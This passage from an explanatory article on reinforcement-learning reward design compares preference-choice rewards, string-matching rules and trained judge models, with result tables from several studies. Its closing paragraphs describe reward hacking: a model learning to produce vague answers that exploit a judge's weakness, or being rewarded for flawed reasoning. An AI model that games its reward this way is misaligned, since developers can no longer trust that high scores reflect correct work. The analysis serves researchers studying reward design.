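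The order of the responses was randomised, so always answering A would be right only about half the time. Random guessing also succeeds half the time, twice as often as with four options. Clues such as length remain, so if people had usually preferred the longer response, choosing it would still earn the reward more than half the time.

Training on these choices alone had a side effect: the final answers became very short, which is natural when a single letter earns the full reward. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added some ordinary writing prompts, equal to 5% of a general prompt collection, and had a reward model score the replies. This part of the objective had a weight of 0.1. They compared the result with training on the full prompt collection using the reward model alone. These are average scores on seven tests of writing, chat and instruction following:

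| Model | Before training | Reward model alone | A/B choices plus a little reward model | Gain over reward model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 | 0.5 |

The first two models, which had already learned to reason at length before answering, gained the most. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, accounts for nearly half of the average gain, but all seven scores rose.

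These results suggest that practice at choosing between answers can help a model write better ones. Liu and colleagues found no such improvement on open questions after supervised multiple-choice training. Reasoning may explain the difference, because the reward reinforces the model's written account of what makes a reply good, and the model can use similar reasoning when it writes its own. But some of the gain could come from the small reward-model component, which trained open writing directly. The published comparisons don't include a run with that component alone.

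Zhang and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-weight reasoning model with DPO on the same pairs, and it scored 33.8. They conclude that the A/B format uses the preferences better. But the DPO model didn't have the extra prompts or the reward model, so we can't attribute the entire 7-point gap to the format.

### What it costs to grade text

Rewarding answer text removes most lucky guesses, but the developer must then be able to recognise a right answer in any wording. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, studied this problem using a Chinese collection of 638,000 college-level multiple-choice questions with the distractors removed. They found that a simple rule could reliably check only 45.4% of the answers to such questions.

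They trained Qwen2.5-7B with two kinds of grading. One was a rule that checked whether the reference answer appeared anywhere in the response. The other was a judge model with 7 billion weights, which they had trained on 160,000 verdicts from a judge ten times its size. The results diverged as the training set grew:

| Training questions | College subjects, rule | College subjects, judge | School mathematics, rule | School mathematics, judge |
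|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% | 51.7% | 65.0% |

More training with the rule eventually made the models worse. Such a rule can reject right answers that are worded differently, and it can also accept wrong ones. If the question is which gas plants give off, it accepts "plants take in oxygen and give off carbon dioxide" because the response contains the word "oxygen". Rewarding partial overlap in wording gave even worse results than requiring the whole reference.

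Supervised training on the same kind of answers, without reasoning, reached 23.1% on the college subjects and 45.7% in mathematics. With 30,000 training questions, reinforcement learning with the trained judge reached 27% to 31% on the college subjects and 61% to 63% in mathematics, depending on the algorithm and the form of the reward.

These figures may somewhat overstate the judge's advantage. The large model that taught the small judge also graded the final tests, so a model trained on the small judge's rewards would tend to score well with the large one too. To check the large judge, Su and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o. On college subjects, the two had a Cohen's kappa above 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If each judge accepts a quarter of the answers, a kappa of 0.88 means they disagree on about 4.5% of all answers. But no person checked the verdicts, and two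 language models can make the same mistake.

A judge also has to read every response. With eight attempts at each of 10,000 questions, that is 80,000 verdicts per pass through the data, whereas comparing letters takes almost no computation. A small judge reduces the computation, but the model scored 58.8% in mathematics with an untrained 7-billion-weight judge, compared with 62.7% with the large one. Training the small judge removed this gap.

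Letter rewards with ten options and good distractors may be wrong only slightly more often than a judge. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest. With four options, 10% of its attempts earn a reward by luck, and with ten options 4% do. Guo and colleagues measured higher rates of right answers with flawed reasoning, 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten, partly because flawed reasoning can do better than guessing.

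The effect of rewarding wrong reasoning or wrong answers also depends on whether the errors are random or consistent. Blind guesses are right at random, so rewarding them doesn't reinforce any particular argument for long. If a judge tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, such as a vague one that mentions the right gas, training will make the model produce more of it. Letter rewards reinforce elimination in the same way, but a developer can reduce this by improving the distractors before training starts. With a judge, the developer may discover the weakness only after the model has learned to exploit it.
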